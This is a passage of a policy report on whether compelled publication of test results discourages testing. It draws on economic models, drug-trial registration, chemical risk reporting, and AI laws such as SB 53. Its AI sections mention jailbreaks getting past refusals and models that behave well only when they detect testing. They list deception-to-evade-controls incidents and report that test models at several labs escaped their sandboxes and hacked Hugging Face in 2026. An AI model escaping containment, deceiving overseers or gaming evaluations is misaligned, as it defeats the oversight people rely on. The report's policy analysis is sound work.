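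An example with illustrative numbers shows how this can change a firm's decision. Buyers value a product at anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally common, and the product costs nothing to make. Its harm is either 0 or 0.8, with equal chance. If the price is p and buyers expect harm h, a share 1 − p − h of them value the product at p + h or more and buy it, so the firm earns p(1 − p − h). The firm earns the most at a price of (1 − h)/2, which gives a profit of (1 − h)²/4.

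| What buyers know | Harm they expect | Firm's profit before the cost of testing |
|---|---|---|
| The test found no harm | 0 | 0.25 |
| The firm has not tested | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| The test found harm | 0.8 | 0.01 |

Under a mandate, a firm that tests is equally likely to earn 0.25 or 0.01, which averages 0.13. A firm that doesn't test earns 0.09, so the test is worth 0.04.

Under voluntary disclosure, a firm with a bad result can stay silent and earn the same as if it had never tested. Half the time the result is good, and publishing it raises the firm's profit to 0.25. A silent firm earns at most 0.09, so the test is worth at least half the difference, or 0.08. If buyers suspect that silent firms are hiding something, those firms earn less and the test is worth more, up to 0.12.

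A publication mandate reduces testing only when a test costs more than it is worth to the firm under the mandate, but less than it is worth without one. The firm will run a test that costs 0.03 with or without a mandate, will run one that costs 0.06 only if there is no mandate, and will never run one that costs 0.15.

### When less testing does harm

Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for society. In their numerical examples, 90% of buyers value the product at 5 and the rest at 7, and the harm is either 4 or 6. Testing costs 0.2 for half the firms and 1 for the other half. Social welfare is the product's value to the people who buy it, minus the harm and the cost of testing.

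| | Harm is usually low | Harm is usually high |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the harm is 4 | 80% | 25% |
| Value of a test under a mandate | 0.22 | 0.175 |
| Value of a test under voluntary disclosure | 0.53 | 0.218 |
| Firms that test under a mandate | Half | None |
| Firms that test under voluntary disclosure | Half | Half |
| Social welfare under a mandate | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Social welfare under voluntary disclosure | 0.70 | 0.163 |

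When harm is usually low, the same firms test under mandatory and voluntary disclosure, and the mandate is better because buyers also see the bad results. When harm is usually high, the mandate stops all testing. Voluntary disclosure is then slightly better, because buyers at least find out which products are safer.

Less testing is not always a loss. In the earlier example, suppose every firm can test at a cost of 0.06. Without a mandate they all test, because buyers would otherwise suspect them. Each firm then earns 0.13 − 0.06 = 0.07 on average, less than the 0.09 it would earn if nobody tested. Buyers gain exactly as much from the information as the firms lose, so the testing brings no net benefit.

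Shavell's earlier work was more favourable to mandates. According to *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017), Shavell showed in 1994 that if buyer and seller start out equally well informed, voluntary disclosure leads to too much testing and a mandate leads to the right amount. Polinsky and Shavell, however, expect that firms under a mandate will usually test too little, because a firm captures only part of the information's value to its buyers.

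Too little testing seems the more likely problem with severe AI risks. In these economic models, the people harmed are the firm's own customers, who pay less for a dangerous product. But if an AI model helps somebody make a biological weapon, most of the victims will never have bought anything from the developer. Customers may then care little about the test results, so a good result earns the developer little, while publishing a bad one may still lead to lawsuits and action by regulators.

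### Why a firm might refuse a free test

In the worked example, a test has some value even under a mandate because a good result adds 0.16 to the firm's profit and a bad one subtracts only 0.08, but that will not be true of every product.

Suppose a hospital will buy an AI system if it thinks the chance of a serious flaw is below 50%, and it currently puts the chance at 30%. The developer can make the sale without testing. If it tests and must publish the result, it has a 30% chance of losing the sale and gains nothing from a good result. The developer should therefore refuse the test even if it is free.

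Without a mandate, the same developer might have to run the test, because a hospital that knew the test was free could reasonably ask why it had seen no result, and assume the worst. Bar-Gill and Porat describe Matthews and Postlewaite's *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1984) as one of the first papers to analyse testing and disclosure together, and say it assumes that testing costs nothing. Dranove and Jin illustrate the danger of a mandate with a drug company that might limit its studies of side effects if it had to disclose all the findings.

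A duty to publish results is most likely to discourage tests of products that already sell well. An unknown developer may need a good safety result to win its first large customer, but a developer whose customers already trust it has less to gain from a good result and more to lose from a bad one.

### How strict enforcement can reduce testing further

Polinsky and Shavell assume that firms obey the mandate. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) considers firms that may break it. In their model, a firm can pay for a test, which may show that the product is good, show that it is harmful, or be inconclusive. If the firm publishes nothing, an agency inspects the product. If the agency finds a fault, it also learns whether the firm knew about it, and fines the firm if it did.

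A firm will publish a bad result only if the expected fine for hiding it is at least as large as the expected profit from hiding it. Suppose a harmful product earns $10 million if nobody finds out and nothing if they do, and the agency detects 20% of faults. Hiding the result brings an expected profit of 80% of $10 million, or $8 million. The fine must be at least $40 million, because 20% of $40 million is $8 million.

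Stricter enforcement makes firms more honest about the results they publish, but it also gives them less reason to test. A firm that had planned to hide bad results must now take the possible fine into account. Inspections can also make not testing more profitable. When an agency inspects a product and finds nothing wrong, the public trusts the product more, even though the firm has published nothing. Dahm and colleagues call this the "confidence effect". A firm that can gain public trust without testing has less to gain from a good test result.

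Dahm and colleagues give an example in which the best policy lets firms hide some results, even if extra inspections would cost nothing. One enforcement policy covers two markets, and strict enforcement would end all testing in one of them, where the public would be better off with selectively published results than with none.

A fine for hiding results falls only on firms that have them. An AI developer that tested for large-scale manipulation and hid the result could face a penalty, while one that never ran the test would not. If a government raises fines for concealment without also requiring the test, it makes skipping the test more attractive.

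### How firms choose easy tests

Firms also choose which tests to run. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) study a seller that privately picks a test, then publishes or hides the result. Buyers learn which test the seller picked only if the seller publishes the result. In their model, sellers are likely to end up using simple pass/fail tests that are too easy to pass.

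In the earlier example of 100 firms, those that knew their scores published anything above 33 and hid the rest. If they instead used a simpler test that certified only whether a product was above 33, they would hide the same products as before, so buyers would pay the same for products with no published result. Firms will prefer the simpler test if it is cheaper or more likely to give a clear result.

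The products that pass average about 67. A product that scored 35 therefore sells as though it were a 67, although it is much closer to the products whose sellers stay silent, which average 33. Prices would reflect quality better if the pass mark were higher. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that a regulator could help by setting a minimum standard for certificates. Sellers in their model prefer accurate and reliable tests, but an accurate test can still have a low pass mark.

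An AI developer could similarly report that a model "did not provide significant help" to novices trying to make a weapon. Readers would learn little from that unless they knew how much help the developer counted as significant. The theoretical model concerns voluntary disclosure, but if a law required developers to publish results and let them choose the tests, they could still choose easy ones.

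In the same model, a seller that had to reveal all its results would have no reason to pay for any test. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect, so the gains from good results and the losses from bad ones cancel out on average. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm still has some reason to test, because it can adjust its price and sell to more people after a good result.

Escudé (2023), in *Covert learning and disclosure*, considers an investigator who works in secret and then reports to a sceptical reader. If the investigator can prove at least some good news, the reader ends up learning everything the investigator found, so the investigator can influence the reader only by choosing what not to find out.

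If readers of system cards were this alert, developers would gain nothing from careful presentation, and any distortion would come from their choice of tests. The laboratory experiment suggests that real readers are more trusting, so developers can probably benefit from both how they present results and which tests they choose.

### Other reasons to test

The worked example assumes that firms test only to impress buyers. Firms also test so that they can fix their products, and this can reverse the result. Suppose a firm that discovers the harm of 0.8 can remove it for 0.18 and then prove that the product is safe. Under a mandate, the firm will make the fix after a bad result, because it then earns 0.25 − 0.18 = 0.07 rather than 0.01. Before the cost of the test, it now earns 0.16 on average if it tests and 0.09 if it does not. The test adds 0.07 and costs 0.06, so the firm will run it.

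Without the mandate, the firm also runs the test but may not fix the product. If most silent firms have never tested, buyers treat a silent firm as nearly average, and a firm that hides a bad result earns close to 0.09, more than the 0.07 it would earn by fixing the product. In this case the mandate leads to the same amount of testing and more repairs.

Even when a defect can be repaired, mandatory disclosure is not always better than voluntary disclosure. Bar-Gill and Porat give the example of a homeowner who suspects that there is water under the house. A surveyor could confirm this, which would allow the owner to limit the damage. But an owner who must tell buyers what the surveyor finds may prefer to skip the survey and sell the house as if it were average. The owners with the most reason to investigate may therefore avoid doing so. Bar-Gill and Porat also find that voluntary disclosure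 can be better if it encourages sellers to investigate more and, as a result, make more repairs before a sale.

AI developers can repair some problems more easily than others. If a test shows that a jailbreak gets past a model's refusals, the developer can train the model further or add a filter, then test it again. It is harder to fix a model that behaves well only when it can tell that it is being tested. This suggests that a publication mandate would discourage tests for that behavior more than tests for jailbreaks.

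Companies also test models to win customers, but this gives them more reason to test capabilities than risks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on how much they disclose, found that they shared less about risks than about capabilities. Only 4 of the 13 companies both evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. The index explains that capability results help sell models, whereas reporting risks could make lawsuits more likely. This fits the prediction that firms hide bad news, though companies that reported nothing may not have run the tests.

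If an accident would ruin a developer by driving away its customers and staff and destroying its reputation, the developer also has reason to test for the danger, even if it has to publish the results. This reason is strongest for harms that would be traced back to the developer, and weaker for harms that are spread across many people or could have come from any of several models.

### What difference liability makes

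Liability law affects these incentives. Under strict liability, a firm must compensate people for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell find that a disclosure mandate then makes no difference to testing. Buyers do not care about the results because they know they will be compensated. The firm still has a reason to test, because it can set a better price if it knows what harm it will have to pay for.

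In the worked example, a test is worth 0.04 to a firm under strict liability, with or without a mandate, so no firm will pay 0.06 for it. Strict liability therefore removes the mandate's disadvantage by removing the extra testing that voluntary disclosure encouraged. It also works less well for catastrophes, since a developer cannot pay more in damages than it owns.

Under the negligence rule, a firm pays damages only if it took too little care. Firms in the model always take enough care to avoid paying, so a duty to publish results can discourage testing just as it does without liability.

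Real firms are less sure that a court would find them careful enough. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI systems, warns that companies suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It cites evidence of this from cyber insurance and says there is no reason to think AI will be different. A company that fears its records could be used against it may prefer not to investigate at all, particularly if it would have to publish what it found. The paper still supports disclosure mandates, and suggests making it easy for companies to report incidents anonymously.

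*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that transparency reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers. It also points out that when developers publicly commit to safety standards, they strengthen the case that reasonable care requires meeting those standards. A developer that skipped a test its rivals routinely ran could then look negligent.

Both accounts may be right about different companies. A published test helps a developer that found a problem and dealt with it, because it is evidence that the developer took care, but it hurts one that found a problem and released the model anyway. Developers that would not act on a bad result are therefore the most likely to avoid a test for legal reasons.

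### Requiring the test as well as the result

Polinsky and Shavell point out that a duty to publish does not reduce testing if the government can regulate testing perfectly. A firm that has to run a test cannot avoid a bad result by skipping it, so the duty to publish only gives buyers more information. Golding adds that compulsory testing gives firms a reason to improve their products, because they know buyers will see the score. Whether compulsory testing is worthwhile depends on how much quality improves and how much the tests cost.

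Regulators do not know enough to specify every useful test. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of American bicycle makers, which must test whether their brakes can stop a 150-pound rider but need not test them with a heavier rider or check how long the cables last. Mattress makers must expose their products to a flame for 30 minutes but need not test whether the smoke is poisonous. A duty to publish all results could still discourage companies from running these extra tests.

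The problem is harder for AI because the relevant tests change with each generation of models. A law could require developers to test whether their models can help with biological weapons, and specify how much effort to spend, but nobody may have designed a test yet for the next serious risk. Developers would have to look for that risk voluntarily, knowing that they might have to publish what they found.

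A duty to publish only some test results could also draw effort away from other tests, much as hospitals may neglect safety risks they don't have to report. A developer that had to publish results on biological weapons and cyberattacks might move staff from testing for manipulation to those tests. Its published results would improve even if its overall testing did not.

### A proposed simulation of AI transparency laws

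None of these models is specific to AI developers, and their predictions depend on costs and profits that outsiders cannot observe. Simulating the industry could help explore the question. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulation with six AI developers, an organisation that publishes benchmark scores, a regulator, investors, the media and 51 groups of customers. Language models can play the developers, the regulator and the investors, deciding each month how to spend money or whether to intervene.

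The researchers used a simulation to study the effect of keeping benchmark questions private so that developers cannot train for them. This narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks but widened it on the other three. A rule about information can thus affect tests differently, at least in a simulation.

Dave and colleagues also propose a case on transparency mandates, including SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. A simulated regulator would publish some of what each developer normally keeps private, such as its spending priorities and internal test results. Researchers could then see whether developers changed their priorities or only how they described them.

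The researchers have specified this case but not run it. They present the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, not to predict what real companies will do. The simulation also leaves out the internal tests that developers use to decide whether a model is safe to release. It would need to include those tests, their costs, and the option of not running them before it could show whether a mandate leads developers to test less.

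## What compelled publication did to drug trials and chemical tests

Drug and chemical laws are a better guide to AI testing than carbon rules because they compel companies to reveal test results rather than an outcome such as emissions. In the United States, the requirement to register drug trials and post their results has made bad results harder to hide, although many still appear late or never. American chemical companies had to report evidence of serious risks but seldom had to look for it, and in the mid-1980s most of their products were still untested.

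### What sponsors must register and post

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs and medical devices companies may sell in the United States. Under the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, the sponsor of a trial (the company, university or agency responsible for it) must register it on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public government website, and later post the results there.

The entry describes the trial's purpose and design, where it takes place, who may take part and which outcomes researchers will measure. For example, the sponsor of a heart drug might choose deaths within five years as the primary outcome, the main one readers will use to judge the drug, and blood pressure as a secondary outcome.

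Ethical guidelines say sponsors should register a trial before it starts, but the law gives them until 21 days after the first patient enrols, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025). They must post summary results within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome, though they can get an extension if the FDA has not yet approved the product. Sponsors who miss the deadline can be fined more than $10,000 a day.

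The law exempts many studies. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (2025) lists phase 1 drug trials, which are small early safety studies, among the exemptions, along with device feasibility studies and research that only observes patients.

Naming the primary outcome in advance stops researchers from choosing a flattering one later. Suppose a trial of a useless drug measures 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Researchers who pick their main outcome afterwards can therefore report a success in about 40% of such trials, compared with 2.5% for those who committed to one outcome.

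### Heart trials before and after registration

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. None of the trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, but all of the later ones had.

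| Result on the primary outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 | 2 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| All trials | 30 | 25 |

The share of trials that found a benefit fell from 57% to 8%, but 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on another heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to present that measure as the main one, they might have reported almost as many successes as before.

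Registration is only one possible cause, because all the registered trials were also later ones and the comparison cannot separate registration from other changes around 2000. For example, ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin found no sign that the later treatments were tested against stronger alternatives, since 64% of the later trials used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones.

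Researchers also began to choose more demanding outcomes. In Kaplan and Irvin's list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials had primary outcomes such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. A drug can lower blood pressure without preventing heart attacks. But this change does not explain the whole fall in the share of trials showing a benefit, because among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, that share still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

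Null results are common in very large trials generally. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) found that 33 of 120 such trials (27.5%) significantly favoured the treatment. That is still well above 8%, so the institute may have been testing treatments that were less likely than usual to work.

If registration caused some of the fall, it did so by changing which result researchers presented as the main one, and they could have run the same trials without it. A public agency paid for these trials, so they are weak evidence of how companies decide what to test.

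### Missing and altered results

Many sponsors have failed to post trial results as the law requires. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, found 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9% of these trials and, on time or late, for 63.8%, which left 1,523 without results. The on-time share had not improved since July 2018.

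After adjustment for other differences, companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time that universities and other non-government sponsors had. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest rate, with 31.4% reported on time. DeVito and colleagues suggest that sponsors may have ignored the law because regulators did not appear to be enforcing it.

In 2026, the FDA found that 29.6% of studies past their deadline had no results posted, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Reminds More Than 2,200 Sponsors and Researchers* (2026). The comparable share in 2019 was 36.2%, but the improvement may not be real. The law firm King & Spalding pointed out that the FDA did not disclose which years it had examined.

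On 30 March 2026 the FDA messaged more than 2,200 companies and researchers about missing results from over 3,000 trials, asking for "voluntary compliance" (Wicks and Clissold, 2026, *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*). In October it sent formal noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). Enforcement has been light, but the agency could identify the missing results because the sponsors had registered the trials.

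Compliance is much higher for trials that companies use to win approval. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared trials behind approved psychiatric and neurological drugs before and after the 2007 law applied. Results were posted on ClinicalTrials.gov for 10% of the 101 trials before the law and all 41 after it. Of the 29 earlier trials without positive results, sponsors left 10 unpublished, and journal articles presented another 7 misleadingly. All 6 such trials after the law were published, one with a misleading interpretation.

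Even when a trial's results appear in both a registry and a journal, the two may not match. In one form of mismatch, called outcome switching, the article presents a different main measure from the one registered. For example, a heart trial might be registered to count deaths but published as a success at lowering blood pressure.

Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, compared registry entries with journal articles for late-stage trials published in leading journals in 2016 and early 2017. At least one result differed in 74% of the trials. This figure measures discrepancies in results, not outcome switching, but it does suggest that journals were not reliably checking articles against the registry. Registration makes outcome switching possible to detect, but only if someone compares the article with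 the registry entry.

### Trials that companies choose not to run

A drug company must run trials to sell a new drug in the United States, so a duty to publish the results is unlikely to deter it from running them. The danger that Polinsky and Shavell describe, that firms avoid tests whose results they would have to publish, applies mainly to optional trials, such as those that compare a company's approved drug with a rival's or look for a rare side effect. If a company decides against such a trial, it registers nothing, so nobody can see that a trial is missing.

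None of these studies covers the trials that companies considered but decided not to run. In the study of psychiatric and neurological drugs, the share of trials without positive results fell from 29% before the law to 15% after it, a faint hint that companies had begun to avoid trials that looked likely to fail. But six trials are too few to rule out chance. The study also covers only approved drugs, so it omits those that companies abandoned after bad results.

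A better test would count the optional trials that companies started before and after 2007 and compare them with similar studies that the law exempts. A fall in optional trials would not necessarily harm patients, though, since some serve mainly to advertise a drug.

### The duty to report chemical risks

Under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical must tell EPA if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical poses a substantial risk to health or the environment. The company has 30 days to report, according to EPA's FAQ, *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*.

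EPA expects companies to report early signs of harm, including preliminary results from animal studies. A company should report evidence of cancer, birth defects and other very serious effects even if it thinks no one is exposed to the chemical. For acute poisoning, reporting depends on the oral dose that kills half the test animals. If that dose is below 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the company should report the result regardless of exposure. If it is above 500 milligrams per kilogram, the company need not report it.

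This duty covers information a company already has. EPA says it is "not intended to compel searches for information". A company cannot escape it through negligence or by intentionally avoiding information, and EPA treats a company as knowing whatever a prudent company in its position would know. That standard could cover a manager who refuses to open a laboratory's report, but it is harder to apply to a study that nobody commissioned and no law required.

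The legal scholar Wendy Wagner (2004) argues in *Commons Ignorance* that such duties discourage companies from testing their chemicals. A toxicity test can seldom show that a chemical is safe, because one that does not cause cancer in rats that eat it may still cause birth defects or harm people who inhale it. If the rats do develop cancer, the company must report the result, which EPA may use to justify stricter rules and injured people may use in court.

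Wagner cites a 1984 estimate that nobody had tested the toxicity of about 80% of the toxic substances in commerce, more than 38,000 in all. In the late 1990s, even the chemical industry's trade association found that a third of a sample of high-volume chemicals lacked basic screening data. EPA put the share at about half, and an environmental group at 71%.

These figures do not show how much the reporting duty contributed to the lack of testing. Tests cost money, and customers rarely reward a company for running them. Many of the chemicals were also already on sale before the duty existed. Lawsuits gave companies another reason to avoid evidence. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2024), Wagner argues that companies have delayed or reduced their liability by controlling the research that injured people need to prove their case. Isolating the effect of section 8(e)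 would require comparing voluntary testing with and without the duty, which Wagner does not do.

Disclosure may work better once a danger is known. Wagner cites evidence that companies in California cut their use or release of certain carcinogens, relative to the rest of the country, after a state law made them disclose these chemicals. They could not avoid the law by not testing, because earlier studies had already linked the chemicals to cancer.

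### Laws that specify the tests

EPA could order companies to test chemicals, but it generally needed some evidence of risk first, and it often had none because nobody had tested the chemical. One attempt to require tests for damage to the nervous system took more than 13 years and ended with partial testing of ten chemicals. In 2016, Congress made it easier for EPA to order tests.

Makers of new pesticides, by contrast, must run prescribed tests before they can sell them. The same 1984 study found no toxicity information for 38% of pesticides, less than half the share it found for toxic substances as a whole. The gaps were largest among products already on sale when the stricter rules took effect. Pesticides also attract more attention than most chemicals, so the testing requirement may not explain the whole difference.

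The European Union applies a similar approach to most industrial chemicals. Under its REACH regulation of 2006, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply specified safety data before selling it. Higher tonnages require more data. A company can sometimes use existing studies, or data on a similar substance, instead of running a new test.

The FDA also orders specific studies of some drugs and devices after approving them, and it keeps a record of these studies that journalists could check. In *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, Hilzenrath (2026) found hundreds behind schedule. Companies may still finish them. RAPS's *Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026) reports that, in a medical journal's analysis, companies had completed the required or promised studies for nearly nine in ten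 drugs.

These laws differ in what they let outsiders notice:

| Duty | Example | What outsiders can see is missing | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report known dangers | Section 8(e) | Usually nothing | Concealed results and tests never run |
| Register each test in advance | ClinicalTrials.gov | Results of registered tests | Tests never started |
| Run every test on a list | Pesticide rules, REACH | Required tests | Dangers the list does not cover |

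When Wagner wrote in 2004, the EPA was still struggling to develop tests for chemicals that disrupt hormones, so a pesticide maker could complete every required test and still not know whether its product disrupted hormones.

For AI, a law could require a short list of tests and require developers to register any others in advance. A developer could not skip a required test for biological weapons unnoticed, or quietly drop a bad result from a registered test for manipulation. But it could still choose not to test for manipulation at all.

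## What AI laws require developers to publish

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules, but it does not require any particular test. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The European Union specifies in more detail which risks developers must assess, but most of the results go to a regulator instead of the public.

### Who SB 53 covers, and for which risks

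SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the law's text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 116 days to reach that total. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

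| Duty | Which developers | Who sees the information |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Large | The public |
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | All | The public |
| Publish summaries of each new model's risk assessments and their results | Large | The public |
| Summarise any assessments of the risks of using models inside the company | Large | State officials |
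| Report critical safety incidents | All | State officials |

The assessments concern only "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

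This definition excludes a good deal of harm. If a model helped 1,000 unconnected fraudsters steal $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion but probably not count as a single incident. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The law also excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, so a developer can argue that its model adds little to what a textbook provides. Large-scale manipulation and discrimination are not on the list, although some developers cover them in their own frameworks.

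### Rules that developers write for themselves

A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects. They include how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside testers, how it protects its models from theft, and how it manages the risks of models that only its staff use. The developer must also describe how it takes account of national and international standards and industry best practices.

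The law lets each developer decide the substance of its framework on these subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities and its choice of tests. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that an earlier version of the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans, and the final law takes the same approach.

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if it doesn't. In this respect, the law is stricter than the EU's old Non-Financial Reporting Directive (NFRD), which required companies to describe their policies but did not itself oblige them to follow those policies.

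However, a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. Suppose one developer promises to test whether each new model helps 200 volunteers plan a biological attack, and another promises to "consider appropriate evidence". If neither runs the volunteer test, only the first has clearly broken its framework. A lawyer might therefore advise the first developer to remove the number of volunteers, or the whole test, from the framework's next version.

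A developer can remove a test from its framework at any time if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Readers can then compare the two versions and ask why the test was removed. A developer that never promised to run the test does not have to justify leaving it out.

The reports that accompany new models depend on the framework too. When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk it conducted under its framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. If the framework does not call for a particular test, the developer may have no result to summarise. A large developer could not easily comply without assessing anything, because its framework must describe how it checks for dangerous capabilities, but it could comply by running a few quick tests.

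California's legislature justified SB 53 partly by finding that developers' voluntary reports were inconsistent, and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law makes reporting mandatory but does little to standardise it. Two developers can both comply while summarising different tests with different pass marks. They can also keep their existing format, since a system card that contains the required information counts as the report.

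SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable at the time and made in good faith. Developers may redact documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

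### The case for letting developers choose

SB 53's approach comes from the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which called it "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study published in November by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, explains the reasoning in more detail. Lawmakers risk locking in rules that do not work if they act early and leaving the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Because companies have much of the technical expertise, they design the safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims.

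Flexibility is useful when tests go out of date quickly. If California had written a list of compulsory tests in 2025, developers might still be running them long after the tests stopped distinguishing between models. A fixed list can also miss obvious dangers. Bicycle makers, for example, had to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one.

Lawmakers will learn only about the risks that developers choose to examine. If no developer tests whether a model can sabotage a power grid, for example, the reports will contain no evidence that it can, and lawmakers may conclude that the danger is small.

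Before the bill passed, its sponsors also removed some of its means of checking developers' claims. To meet opponents' objections, they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a later analysis by the Assembly committee. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and removed the Attorney General's power to change which developers the law covers. A state department will instead recommend changes to the legislature each year.

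The Carnegie study calls SB 53 "a critical first step" and urges California to build its capacity to evaluate models. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, also helped write the California report, so the study is better read as supporters explaining the approach than as an independent assessment. It says one of the main choices California still faces is how detailed the frameworks should be. That choice will largely determine whether readers can tell if a developer has kept its promises.

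### What only the state sees

A developer must publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to other people. If its own staff use a powerful model for months before release, the public can read the company's framework for managing the risks during that time, but not what the company found.

A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. Here too, a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise, although its framework must explain how it assesses these risks.

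The same office receives reports of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The incidents that count are:

- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or unauthorised access or changes to them, that results in death or injury
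- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model's deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

From January 2027 the office must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report that combines and anonymises the details of these incidents, so rival developers will not learn which company had which problem. American cement makers, by contrast, could look up each other's emissions plant by plant.

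Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, and only large developers have to pay them. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the $1 million limit is 0.002% of a year's sales, a smaller share than many French companies risked by not filing carbon reports. The limit applies to each violation, so a developer that broke several promises could owe more. A public lawsuit over safety could also drive away customers and staff, which may deter a developer more than the fine.

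SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. This could help reveal hidden test results, as employees' testimony does in Polinsky and Shavell's model. An employee could also report a skipped test, but skipping it would break the law only if the company had promised the test in its framework.

### The incidents that SB 53 missed

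In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of these incidents triggered SB 53's reporting rules. The public learned of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

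The law's definitions suggest why. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and breaking into a company's computers usually doesn't. Deception counts only if a model deceives its own developer and catastrophic risk rises materially. The models were also still in testing, so OpenAI did not yet have to publish a report on them.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. It was the first major developer to call for changes to the law, which it had once opposed. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around a developer's own controls.

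The monitoring requirement would be a significant change because it would oblige developers to look for something specific whether or not their frameworks mentioned it, which SB 53 does not currently do. But the proposed definition is narrow. It closely fits the July attack but would not cover a model in training that gave a tester workable instructions for making a pathogen. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to support the change, since a company that has already disclosed an embarrassing incident gains if its rivals must disclose theirs.

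In November, the Carnegie study still listed getting enough information about serious incidents to the government among the things that California needed to do.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's legislature first passed a bill that differed markedly from California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amendment that became law in March 2026 brought it close to the California law, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. New York's amended text, *S. 8828*, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same computing and revenue thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, and neither names a test that developers must run.

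| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of framework duty | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
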